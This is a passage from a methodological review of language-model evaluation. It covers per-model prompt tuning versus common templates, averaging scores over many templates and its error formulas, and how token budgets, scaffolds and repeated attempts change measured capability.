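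Even tuning that achieves nothing would also tend to give a tau below 1. On GSM8K the five models started between 80.7% and 85.0%, and with 300 questions those scores are too close to rank. Suppose tuning had no real effect, but a fifth of each model's answers switched at random between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely. Each model's score would typically move by 2.6 points, and the rankings before and after would have an average tau of about 0.4. The measured 0.11 is lower, but well within what one comparison of five models can produce by chance.

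The study has other weaknesses. The researchers ran the search once per model and task, and acknowledge that they didn't measure how much results vary between searches. They had only 56 items for the database task and used all of them for the final test, including 54 they had already used for tuning. In the table of detailed results, the tuned MMLU scores are identical to the GSM8K scores for all five models. This must be a copying error, since those figures would give a tau of 0.2 instead of the reported 0.40, and a different best model from the one identified in the text. The models are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o, the critic, was also one of the models tested.

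Some of the individual gains are far too large to be noise:

| Model and task | Original prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model, OpenbookQA | 66.4 | 96.8 |
| Another closed model, delivery notes | 24.6 | 73.1 |
| An open model with 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| An open model with 123 billion parameters, database queries | 62.5 | 72.6 |

These gains mostly look like repaired format failures. The OpenbookQA grader looks for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and the closed model scored 97.4% when the untuned prompt included a few solved examples, so it could evidently already answer the questions. On the delivery notes, the other closed model had been returning empty fields. In the paper's GSM8K example, the small open model correctly calculates that 91 trees are left but ends with "after 10 years", and the grader takes the last number in the reply. The tuned prompt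 told the model to highlight its answer at the end. On the database task, the large open model had surrounded its output with explanations that the grader couldn't process.

A pilot on each model would have exposed all four faults, and clearer format instructions in a common template might have fixed most of them. So the study is good evidence that evaluators should read replies from every model before finalising a template, but much weaker evidence that they need a different prompt for each model.

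Tuning can also lower scores. The researchers ran a second search on the public benchmarks to choose solved examples as well as instructions, and compared the result with randomly chosen examples. One model's score fell from 92.7% to 82.3% on GSM8K, and another's fell from 97.4% to 85.4% on OpenbookQA.

### Six models on a public leaderboard

Aali and colleagues used larger test sets and better-known models. They tested six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, four of them medical, with five kinds of prompt. The first was HELM's usual zero-shot prompt. The second put the same instruction in the format of DSPy, a library for building and tuning prompts, and the third added a request for step-by-step reasoning. The optimisers BFRS and MIPROv2 produced the last two, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning but could include up to three solved examples, so they weren't zero-shot prompts.

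These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks. The last column gives each model's highest average under any of the prompts:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Same request for steps | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
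| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 59.0 | 60.4 |

The highest score is on average six points above the score with HELM's prompt, and the paper reports that rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Yet the six models come in the same order in every column and under each of the other three prompts. Qwen gained over ten points more than o3 Mini but had started 23 points behind.

The changes in ranking on individual benchmarks come from comparing HELM's prompt with whichever prompt scored highest for each model. The researchers seem to have chosen that prompt by its test scores, so selection bias inflates the highest scores somewhat. It can't inflate the averages much, because the common prompt asking for steps is within half a point of the highest average for every model except Qwen.

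Six models on seven benchmarks make 105 pairs, of which 13 changed order. Most of these changes involve at least one lead that is too small to trust. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard academic questions, o3 Mini led Claude by 77.1 to 76.3 with HELM's prompt and trailed by 78.4 to 80.6 under the highest-scoring ones. Neither gap is significant on 1,000 questions. By the ordinary formula for two separate scores, only one of the 13 pairs has a significant lead in both directions. On GSM8K, Gemini led Qwen by 84.0 to 80.2 and then trailed by 84.2 to 91.9. (A paired test might add one or two more, and a correction for 105 comparisons might remove this one.)

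In this study, replacing a poor common template with a better one produced nearly all the change in ranking that separate prompts did. With the same request for steps, Qwen already led Gemini on GSM8K by 88.7 to 83.1. Switching from that common prompt to each model's highest score reversed only seven of the 105 pairs, and the leads in those seven were at most 2.6 points before and after the switch.

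A result on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations, suggests why. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini scored 34.0 and Claude 21.0. With the request for steps, o3 Mini scored 34.2 and Claude 35.3. o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so under the plain prompt it was reasoning while Claude mostly wasn't. Nearly all leading models now reason unprompted or have a setting for it, so evaluators should expect the request to have a smaller effect and should check that the models' reasoning settings are comparable.

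The researchers ran each optimiser only once per model and benchmark, so the study can't show how much luck affects tuning. They also capped replies at under 200 tokens, which may have cut off some of the models' working.

Their results with a third optimiser, GEPA, show why anyone reporting a tuned score has to name the optimiser. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini beat GPT-4o by 75.3 to 68.7 with prompts from MIPROv2, but GPT-4o beat Gemini by 73.2 to 69.5 with prompts from GEPA. Llama scored 56.5 with MIPROv2, eight points below its score with HELM's ordinary prompt.

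### Reversals that aren't noise

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, set a stricter standard for saying that a ranking has changed. They tested 15 open models with up to seven billion parameters, both zero-shot and with the same two solved examples before every question. In each setting they used 16 combinations of wording and option order, on 2,365 questions per benchmark. They counted a reversal only if one model in a pair led significantly zero-shot and the other led significantly with the examples, using error bars widened to account for all the comparisons on that benchmark.

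Of 270 pairs across four benchmarks, 221 had the same winner in both settings, 16 (6%) reversed, and 33 were too close to call in at least one setting. Tuning an instruction is a different change from adding examples, so it could produce a higher or lower rate of reversals.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved a single model, Llama 3.2 3B. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science, pasting two examples into the question cut its accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%, turning a 3.8-point lead over Qwen2 1.5B into a 16.6-point deficit. When Li and Ni supplied the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation, its accuracy with the options in their original order rose from 67% to 89%. Falcon3 3B's accuracy hardly changed. So a leaderboard that used the pasted format would have badly understated one model's accuracy and measured most of the others fairly.

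### Advice that doesn't carry over

The chess study suggests that a prompt chosen for one model often won't suit others, since most models' best prompts helped some of the other models and hurt the rest. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report a smaller example from the software company EPAM, where they rewrote one instruction for sorting users' messages by intent and tried it on three deployments. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one, fell by 3.4 on another and didn't change on the third. A drop of 3.4 points would take more than 600 messages to be significant if the two versions of the prompt disagreed on a fifth of them, so the exact figures matter less than the difference in direction.

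They conclude that a tuned prompt is tied to the deployment it was tuned on, and that any stored result should identify both. Their system compares two measurements only if they come from the same dataset and evaluation context, which includes the grader's version. The evaluator has to declare in advance what may differ, such as the model or the prompt. This is stricter than the Network's rule because it prevents someone from deciding, after seeing the results, that a difference in prompts was planned.

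Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, tried to find out which part of a prompt matters to which model. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each marked 153 undergraduate essays under 27 prompts. The prompts combined three levels of marking criteria (none, brief grade descriptions, the full rubric), three levels of information about how marks are usually distributed, and three ways of reaching a mark. The researchers measured how far the models' marks were from those of human markers, and calculated how much of the variation between prompts came from each part:

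| Part of the prompt | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking criteria | not significant | not significant | 57% |
| Information about the distribution | 24% | not significant | not significant |
| Way of reaching a mark | 32% | 35% | not significant |

The table is weaker evidence than it appears that the three models work best with different prompts. With 27 prompts per model, the intervals are very wide, running from 29% to 78% for Gemini's 57% and from 8% to 60% for GPT's 35%. Even when an effect is significant for one model and not for another, its size may not differ between them. The percentages also can't be compared directly, because each is a share of that model's own variation and the totals aren't equal. In an analysis of individual essays, the choice of prompt had about five times as much effect on Gemini as on GPT.

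The paper also reports that the best configuration came four or five marks closer to the human markers than the worst. But at each of the three universities, the best and worst results came from different models, so the gap reflects differences between models as well as between prompts. At one university, the researchers compared Gemini with a full rubric to Claude with no rubric. They also chose the best and worst configurations using the same essays on which they measured the gap, so they describe it as an upper bound. They have kept 611 other essays for a later test.

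Even for a single model, one wording is rarely best for every item in a test. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis on four models, found that 54% of the variation for individual examples came from particular wordings suiting particular examples. A prompt tuned for model B on history questions may therefore not be the best for B on science questions, so the tuning items need the same mix of subjects as the evaluation items.

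### A prompt chosen in a pilot

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, combined the two designs by tuning a prompt and then giving it to every model. Their test used 10,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD 2.0. About half can't be answered from the passage, and the right response to those is an empty list. In a pilot, the researchers compared three prompts written by people, one from OpenAI's optimiser, one from MIPROv2 and one from GEPA. The GEPA prompt won with 69.60% exact matches, so they used it for all five zero-shot models:

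| Model | Exact matches (%) | Unanswerable questions it answered anyway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.66 | 11.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.21 | 8.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.39 | 28.88 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.28 | 39.76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.88 | 51.06 |

The paper doesn't name the model used in the pilot or give the number of pilot questions. The introduction mentions prompt optimisation in connection with Claude and Gemini, but both scored more than 15 points above the pilot's 69.60% with the same prompt in the main test. The pilot score lies between those of gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. If the pilot questions were about as hard as the rest, the researchers probably tuned the prompt on one of the weaker models or on a model outside the study.

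This matters little for the gap between the two groups. Gemini and Claude lead the three open models by more than 13 points, and format failures can't explain that because every reply had the required structure. A firmer instruction to leave unanswerable questions blank might narrow the gap, since the open models did especially badly on those questions. A pilot on all five models would have shown whether it does.

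Gemini's lead over Claude is much less secure. A gap of 1.45 points is significant on 10,000 questions, but paraphrasing the prompt can move a strong model's score by as much. Gemini matched the expected wording on 283 more of the answerable questions, while Claude correctly left blank 138 more of the unanswerable ones. An instruction to copy the passage word for word, or to leave a question blank when in doubt, could easily change that balance. When Sekharan and colleagues had another model give credit for answers with the right meaning, Claude led 92.8 to 91.7.

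They could have kept the common template and avoided most of this uncertainty by running the six candidate prompts on all five models and choosing the one with the highest average score. With 200 pilot questions, that would have taken 6,000 short replies, compared with 50,000 in the main test.

### Equal treatment when the prompts differ

Tuning is fair only if every model gets the same chance to benefit. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured what happens otherwise with embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare texts by meaning. Many of these models accept a short instruction, and MTEB, a widely used benchmark for them, lets contributors supply their own. The researchers ran six models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions for each.

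The model bge-large rose from fifth place to third when it used its best instructions and the other five models kept their defaults. Any of the six could finish first, including the one that normally came last, if it used its best instructions and the others used their worst. Part of the rise is luck, because the researchers picked the best instructions by their test scores, but a developer who reports whichever prompt scored best has the same advantage.

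Aali and colleagues make an unequal comparison of this kind. They tuned the prompt for Qwen3 4B and raised its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 65.4% to 78.8%. They remarked that this approaches GPT-4o's 81.7% on HELM's public leaderboard. The leaderboard score came from a default prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how close Qwen would be if GPT-4o's prompt had been tuned too.

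An evaluator who gives each model its own prompt therefore has to keep the tuning procedure the same:

| Same for every model | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt | One model's search begins with fewer faults to repair |
| Tuning items | One model's prompt fits the final test better |
| Number of versions scored, and items per version | One model gets more chances to find a good prompt |
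| Rewriter and the request it receives | One model benefits from better editing |
| Stopping rule | The evaluator stops when the expected winner is ahead |
| Limits on what a rewrite may add | One prompt contains facts, methods or solved examples |

The tuned prompts will differ between models, and so will the failures the rewriter sees, because each model makes its own mistakes. The tuning budget should be measured in prompt versions and runs, because the same time or money allows more attempts on a fast, cheap model than on a slow, expensive one.

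Giving every model the same number of rounds of prompt refinement can still be unfair, because a model that starts with a badly matched prompt may need 20 rounds while another may stop improving after three. The evaluator could fix the number anyway, or stop each search after, say, five rounds without improvement. A fixed number is easier to defend to a developer whose model lost, but stopping when improvement stops gives a better measure of what each model can do. Either is reasonable if the evaluator chooses it before seeing any scores.

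Keeping the starting prompt as a candidate would have prevented Llama's eight-point drop under MIPROv2, provided that the drop showed up on the tuning items. Running each search more than once also helps. Suppose a tuned prompt's true accuracy varies from search to search with a standard deviation of two points. The difference between two tuned models then has an extra standard deviation of 2.8 points, which adding evaluation items will not reduce. Averaging the accuracies of the final prompts from four searches per model would halve it.

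Grading models consistently takes more care when their prompts differ. If one model's prompt asks for the answer on the last line and another's doesn't, a grader that checks only the last line can miss the second model's correct answers, even though it runs the same code for both. The simplest solution is to put the same output format instructions in every prompt and forbid the rewriter to change them. If a model can't follow that format, the evaluator can make the grader more flexible and regrade every model's replies.

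Tuning also makes flaws in the grader matter more, because an optimiser will exploit any reply that earns undeserved marks. Before optimising against a metric, Grynets and colleagues check that a system that does nothing scores worse than a real one. They adopted this rule after tests of a program that converts database code. An empty conversion had outscored their own system on every headline metric they had published until then, partly because the comparison treated two programs with no output as a perfect match.

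The evaluator can then report both scores, since tuning starts from the common template anyway. With P as the common template for the two invented models, A scores 72 before and after tuning, while B rises from 65 to 73. Readers who plan to use a plain instruction like P can choose A, while those who intend to refine the prompt can see that B catches up and will have to choose by something else, such as price.

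## Averaging over many prompts

Evaluators can also use many templates instead of relying on one. They write or generate many suitable templates, test every model with all of them, and report each model's average score and how much it varied across templates. This treats each template as a sample from a large pool of possible templates, just as each test item is a sample from a large pool of possible items.

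In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued for testing models this way and proposed measures for it. The LMentry benchmark had already averaged over templates, but only three per task.

### Two hundred ways to give one instruction

Their main experiment used 25 tasks. Ten were simple language exercises from LMentry, such as writing a word without a given letter, and 15 were difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench Hard. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each task's instruction and removed the faulty versions by hand. That left about 240 versions per task for LMentry and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. Up to 16 open models answered 100 items under each version, giving about 6.5 million answers. Smaller experiments added 14 tasks and four OpenAI models.

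They used Kendall's W to measure how well the templates agreed on the order of the models. W is 1 when every template gives the same ranking and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on LMentry and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates put the models in mostly opposite orders. Chance explains much of the disagreement in the most extreme pair, because 240 templates form more than 28,000 pairs and each template was tested on 100 items. W is better evidence because it uses all the templates.

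They proposed three measures, each for a different purpose:

| Measure | Calculation | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean score over all templates | A developer presenting a new model |
| Maximum | Score under the best template | Someone building a product around one fixed template |
| Combined | Maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)) | Someone choosing a model for many tasks, or for users who write their own prompts |

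The choice of measure can matter a lot. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B had the highest maximum score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

Oddly, the combined measure can rise when a model's best template does worse. Falcon's combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or 0.32. If its best template had scored only 60% and the average had stayed the same, the combined score would have been 0.34. Readers are better off seeing the average and the maximum side by side.

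The maximum is also prone to the winner's curse, in which the top score is inflated by luck, so Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the best template on new items. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changes with the test conditions, especially when the budget is small. It suggests choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the score minus a margin of error.

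### Error from prompts and error from items

Suppose a model's true score varies between templates with a standard deviation of s. If an evaluator draws K templates and n items at random, and the model answers each item once, the standard error of its average score is about

SE = √(s² / K + p(1 − p) / n)

The second term is the familiar error from sampling items. The first is the variation between prompts divided by the number of prompts. These are the standard errors in percentage points when s is 4 points and the model scores 60%:

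| Templates | 100 items | 1,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

With 1,000 items, using ten templates instead of one cuts the error from 4.3 points to 2.0. With one template, no number of items can bring the error below 4 points, because adding items doesn't reduce the error from the choice of template.

An evaluator can use ten templates without running more prompts by dividing the 1,000 items among them, 100 each. The error is still about 2.0 points. To save money on the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues similarly drew a template at random for each item, and they repeated the procedure 20 times.

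Leaving out the first term makes error bars less trustworthy as a test grows. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better. Language models stood in for the voters. With one grading model and one grading prompt, the usual 95% intervals did reasonably well on 100 comparisons, but on 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time. The extra data had narrowed the intervals around a value that was slightly off. (The "right value" here was the average over three grading models and five prompts, so the error comes from both.)

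A standard deviation of 4 points is high for a strong model with clear instructions. If s is 1 point, using ten templates instead of one reduces the error on 1,000 items only from 1.8 points to 1.6, and adding items helps more. Messing found about 1 point of variation between prompts on 200 MMLU questions, where four prompts gave average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Terms involving the prompt made up 2.7% of the error variance, compared with about 80% for differences between questions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that prompts added little variation compared with other sources, although it sampled only three prompting strategies.

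Romanou and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in most open models' marks to wording, but they counted changes in individual answers, so their finding doesn't contradict these results. If a new wording makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score doesn't change. Changes like these average out over many items, and only a shift in the overall score contributes to the first term.

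The number of templates needed depends on s. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, suggest finding this number with a trial run. The evaluator tests one fairly cheap model under 100 prompt variants, draws smaller groups of variants at random, and looks for the smallest group size that nearly always gives an average within one point of the average for all 100.

The ordinary formula, (1.96 × s)², gives about 61 templates if s is 4 points and about four if s is 1. When s is 4, the trial run would suggest only about 40, because 40 is a large share of the 100 templates used as the reference. The trial run therefore somewhat underestimates the number needed for a larger pool. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many variants as Llama 3.3 70B, so a number found with a small model may also be enough for a larger model in the same family.

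### Comparing models under the same prompts

A template effect that two models share cancels out when they are compared, just as shared item difficulty does. Only the part of the effect that differs between the models adds error to the comparison.

Under the four templates used earlier to illustrate prompt sensitivity, model A led model B by 5, −2, 4 and 5 points, an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 3.4. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of four gives a standard error of 1.7 points. Because four templates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 3.18 instead of 1.96 and runs from about −2 to +8. One template would have been enough if A's lead had been exactly three points under every template.

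An evaluator who divides the items among the templates should therefore pair each item with the same template for every model, so that the shared part of the effect still cancels out.

Rewording a prompt often affects models differently. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of originality that asks models to imagine life on another planet, tried its prompt in six wordings. The rank correlation of the models' scores between pairs of wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Each model gave only ten responses to each new wording, so some of the disagreement is probably noise.

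The same problem affects tests of agents, where the software around the model supplies the system prompt and tools. Messing counts this software as part of the prompt and re-analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, using results for 17 models under six of these programs. Particular pairings of model and software typically moved scores 3.5 points above or below the score expected from the average effects of each. The published error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, but all 16 pairs overlapped once the error bars included this variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also warns that such pairings can change a ranking even when the models' average effects stay the same.

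Graders can also cause this error if they differ in which systems they favour. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding more items futile against this kind of error.

### Estimating 100 templates for the price of two

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the spread of scores across templates from about 2% of those answers, the same number as running two templates in full.

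Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval works like this:

1. Pick cells at random, keeping the number of runs about equal for every template and every question.
2. Run the model on those cells and mark the answers.
3. Fit a formula that gives the chance of a correct answer in any cell.
4. Use the formula to fill in the empty cells, then average each row to get a score for each template.

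In its simplest form, the formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is higher for templates that work better and β is higher for harder questions. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of a correct answer under an ordinary template. A template with a θ that is 0.4 higher raises the chance to 60%. On an easy question, the same template might raise it from 88% to 92%. The formula is known as the Rasch model, and educational testing has used it for decades.

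Simple averages would be too coarse to be useful with so few runs. With 200 runs spread over 100 templates, each template gets two questions, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The formula corrects for how hard those two questions were. More complex versions also use features of the template's text, so that results for one template help estimate the scores of similar ones.

The output is a full distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 5% quantile (the score that one template in 20 falls below) as what a user with no prompting experience might get, and the 95% quantile as what an expert might achieve. On all three benchmarks they tried, 200 runs per task were enough to estimate the median accurately, but the extreme quantiles generally needed more.

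The simple formula assumes that a good template helps with every question. Sadrieh found that particular wordings suit particular examples, which suggests that this assumption is often false. The method still did well when checked against complete results, presumably because such mismatches average out, but its predictions for single questions are less trustworthy.

The team also tested 15 open models on MMLU with 100 templates that differed mostly in formatting. Scores averaged over all subjects varied fairly little between templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart. But a subject has only about 250 questions on average. If any two of 100 equally good templates produced different answers to a fifth of the questions, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points. The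 gap within a subject is therefore weak evidence that some templates are really better.

### Separating the sources of variation

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) applies a related method, generalised linear mixed models, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. Like the Rasch model, mixed models can estimate a language model's ability and each question's difficulty. But they treat the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimate how much that population varies, so the results can also apply to questions that weren't in the test.

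The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Generalised accuracy has wider error bars because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Mixed models give it narrower error bars than simple averaging does, but they require more assumptions.

The variation in results can be split into variation between questions and variation within each question. On two tasks from BIG-bench Hard, one with questions about simple tables and one about whether arguments are valid, a group of models averaged about 83%. Results on any one table question were more consistent than those on any one argument question, but the table questions differed more from each other.

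NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, divides variation into only two parts, neither of which is the prompt, and Messing describes the report the same way. An evaluator who uses this split with a single template will get error bars that don't cover the choice of template. If the evaluator uses several templates without labelling them in the data, their effects will mix with the model's ordinary inconsistency.

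A mixed model can include prompts as a further source of variation, as Messing's does. It needs a prompt term if the claim is about reasonable prompts in general, but not if the claim is only about ten published templates, just as a claim about accuracy on one benchmark needs no allowance for questions outside it.

### Which prompts belong in the average

The error formula assumes that the templates are random draws from some pool, but nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts to draw from. Most studies ask a language model for paraphrases, and these may not resemble what people write. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, paraphrases by GPT-4o barely lowered most models' scores and raised those of some open models. The researchers suggest that the models may cope well with paraphrases, or that GPT-4o made the questions easier by standardising the language. If GPT-4o did make the questions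 easier, averaging over such paraphrases would understate how much scores vary in real use.

Mizrahi and colleagues partly answer this objection. About 10% of the automatic paraphrases for LMentry and 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard were faulty, but leaving them in hardly changed the rankings. This suggests that the faulty paraphrases mattered little, but it doesn't show whether the paraphrases resemble real prompts. Better evidence comes from the 14 extra tasks, for which people had written 7 to 12 instructions each. Rankings varied across these instructions too, with W between 0.32 and 0.91.

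In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) try to make automatic paraphrases more realistic. They ask a model for one specific kind of change at a time, such as a more formal style or African American English, and then filter the results for accuracy, meaning and naturalness. Human annotators accepted 93% of the formal-style paraphrases that passed the filter, but only 43% of the switches between active and passive voice. The researchers had little data on how people really write prompts, so they took their rules from linguistics. For a test of capability, a simpler solution is to have several colleagues draft the instruction independently.

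Another objection is that bad prompts lower the average. In Mizrahi and colleagues' test of OpenAI models, the benchmark's original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, davinci, they scored 21 points higher on average. Messing's fifth MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were so long that they were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance from 2.7% to 70%.

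Messing excluded that prompt under a rule that every version must keep the same task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. A rule like this is fair because the evaluator can apply it by reading the prompts, before seeing any scores. Dropping whichever prompts score worst would bias the average upwards. Using the median also helps, since one or two broken prompts barely affect it. But if the test is meant to measure how well the model works for ordinary users, the result should include the low scores, because ordinary users do write vague prompts.

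An average also doesn't show the most a model can do. On LMentry, models based on Llama matched those based on T5, an older Google model, when each used its best template, but the Llama models had lower averages because they failed almost completely on many paraphrases. Someone testing for dangerous abilities would care about the best template, and the average would make the Llama models look safer than they are. PromptEval's 95% quantile helps only partly, because it describes the better templates in the pool. If the pool contains only reformatted versions of one instruction, an expert could probably write a better prompt.

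An evaluator who needs both the average and the maximum score can use the templates written for the average as candidates for the maximum. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues ran all of the roughly 175 templates per task on ten items, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. For a task with 100 items, this takes about 3,600 runs, compared with 17,500 for running every template on every item.

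## What prompting alone fails to reveal

Even after choosing the best of 175 templates, an evaluator could raise the score without changing the prompt's wording, by letting the model reason for longer, giving it tools, accepting several attempts or training it a little more.

Call a complete setup E: the template, the settings, the tools and the number of attempts. If capability means the most that somebody could get out of model M, then

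capability of M = the highest S(M, E) over every setup E that this person could afford

A test tries one setup, so its score, if the marking is sound, shows only that the model can do at least that well under the tested conditions. Model A's 14 out of 20 is good evidence that A can answer about half of such questions when asked that way, but a score of 2 out of 20 would not limit how well A might do with another setup. The chance that another setup would do far better depends on what the evaluator has already tried.

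### More room to work

The simplest change is to let the model write more before it answers. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) varied the number of reasoning tokens allowed to two open models, mainly on 60 problems from a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 37.8% with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. An evaluator who had set the limit at 2,000 would have missed 16 points, and rewording the prompt would probably not have recovered them. (Yang and Li's optimisers couldn't make up for a tight limit either.)

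Tasks that take many steps can use far more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report experiments from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that kept the prompts and software fixed and raised the budget. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. When the record of a run grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier steps so that the model could carry on. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. These are the average gains over the budgets that published tests typically use:

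| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

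The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems per model. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the table's comparison starts from the top of the typical token range, while some published tests of these benchmarks allow less than a million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the same line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%.

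On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly moved when the token budget grew more than 600-fold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, check its work and recover from mistakes. If a model hasn't learned a fact, more reasoning may not supply it. They add that the grader or the software could have hidden a gain, so the flat curve doesn't prove that the models had reached their limit.

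AISI found some of the largest effects in cybersecurity. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several runs of each.

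A tight token budget lowers measured performance most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more than older ones. Among models released over the past year, the trend in this length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the smaller budget had also made progress look slower than it was.

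An evaluator can check for this problem without running the test at every budget. One set of runs at the largest budget gives a curve of score against tokens used, if tasks not yet solved at each point count as failures. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score underestimates the maximum. The low end of the curve is less reliable when the model knows its budget, because a model given only a million tokens might have worked faster and submitted sooner.

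### Tools and the software around the model

Tools can make a hard question trivial. A model that can run code could answer nearly every item in the date test by calling a standard calendar function. The evaluator defined the test as date arithmetic without tools, so a 60% score would still measure that skill correctly, but it would be a poor guide to whether a product with a code tool can count the days in a lease.

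A scaffold is the software that passes the model's actions to its tools, returns the results and decides when to stop. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) tested the common assumption that a commercial scaffold would get much more out of a model than an evaluator's simple one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe generates several possible actions at each step and has the model rate them.

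METR compared ReAct and Triframe with Claude Code and Codex, the products that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It measured the length of software task a model can complete and used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples with Opus 4.5, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

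Opus 4.5's success rate with Claude Code hadn't levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the result barely changed. This tempers the cybersecurity findings, which AISI cautions may not extend to all software tasks. However, METR compared only two models and two reasonable kinds of scaffold, so its results are no reason to think that a single reply without tools would have done as well as either scaffold.

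### Several attempts

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each try, ten independent tries will include at least one correct solution 89% of the time. Whether this counts as being able to solve the problem depends on if anyone can tell which try was right. A programmer with good tests can run all ten programs and keep the one that passes. Someone who asks a medical question ten times and gets four different answers may be no better off.

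The scoring also has to keep a model from passing by guessing. With four answer options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time, so a test that accepts any correct attempt is nearly useless for multiple-choice questions. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam before running it.

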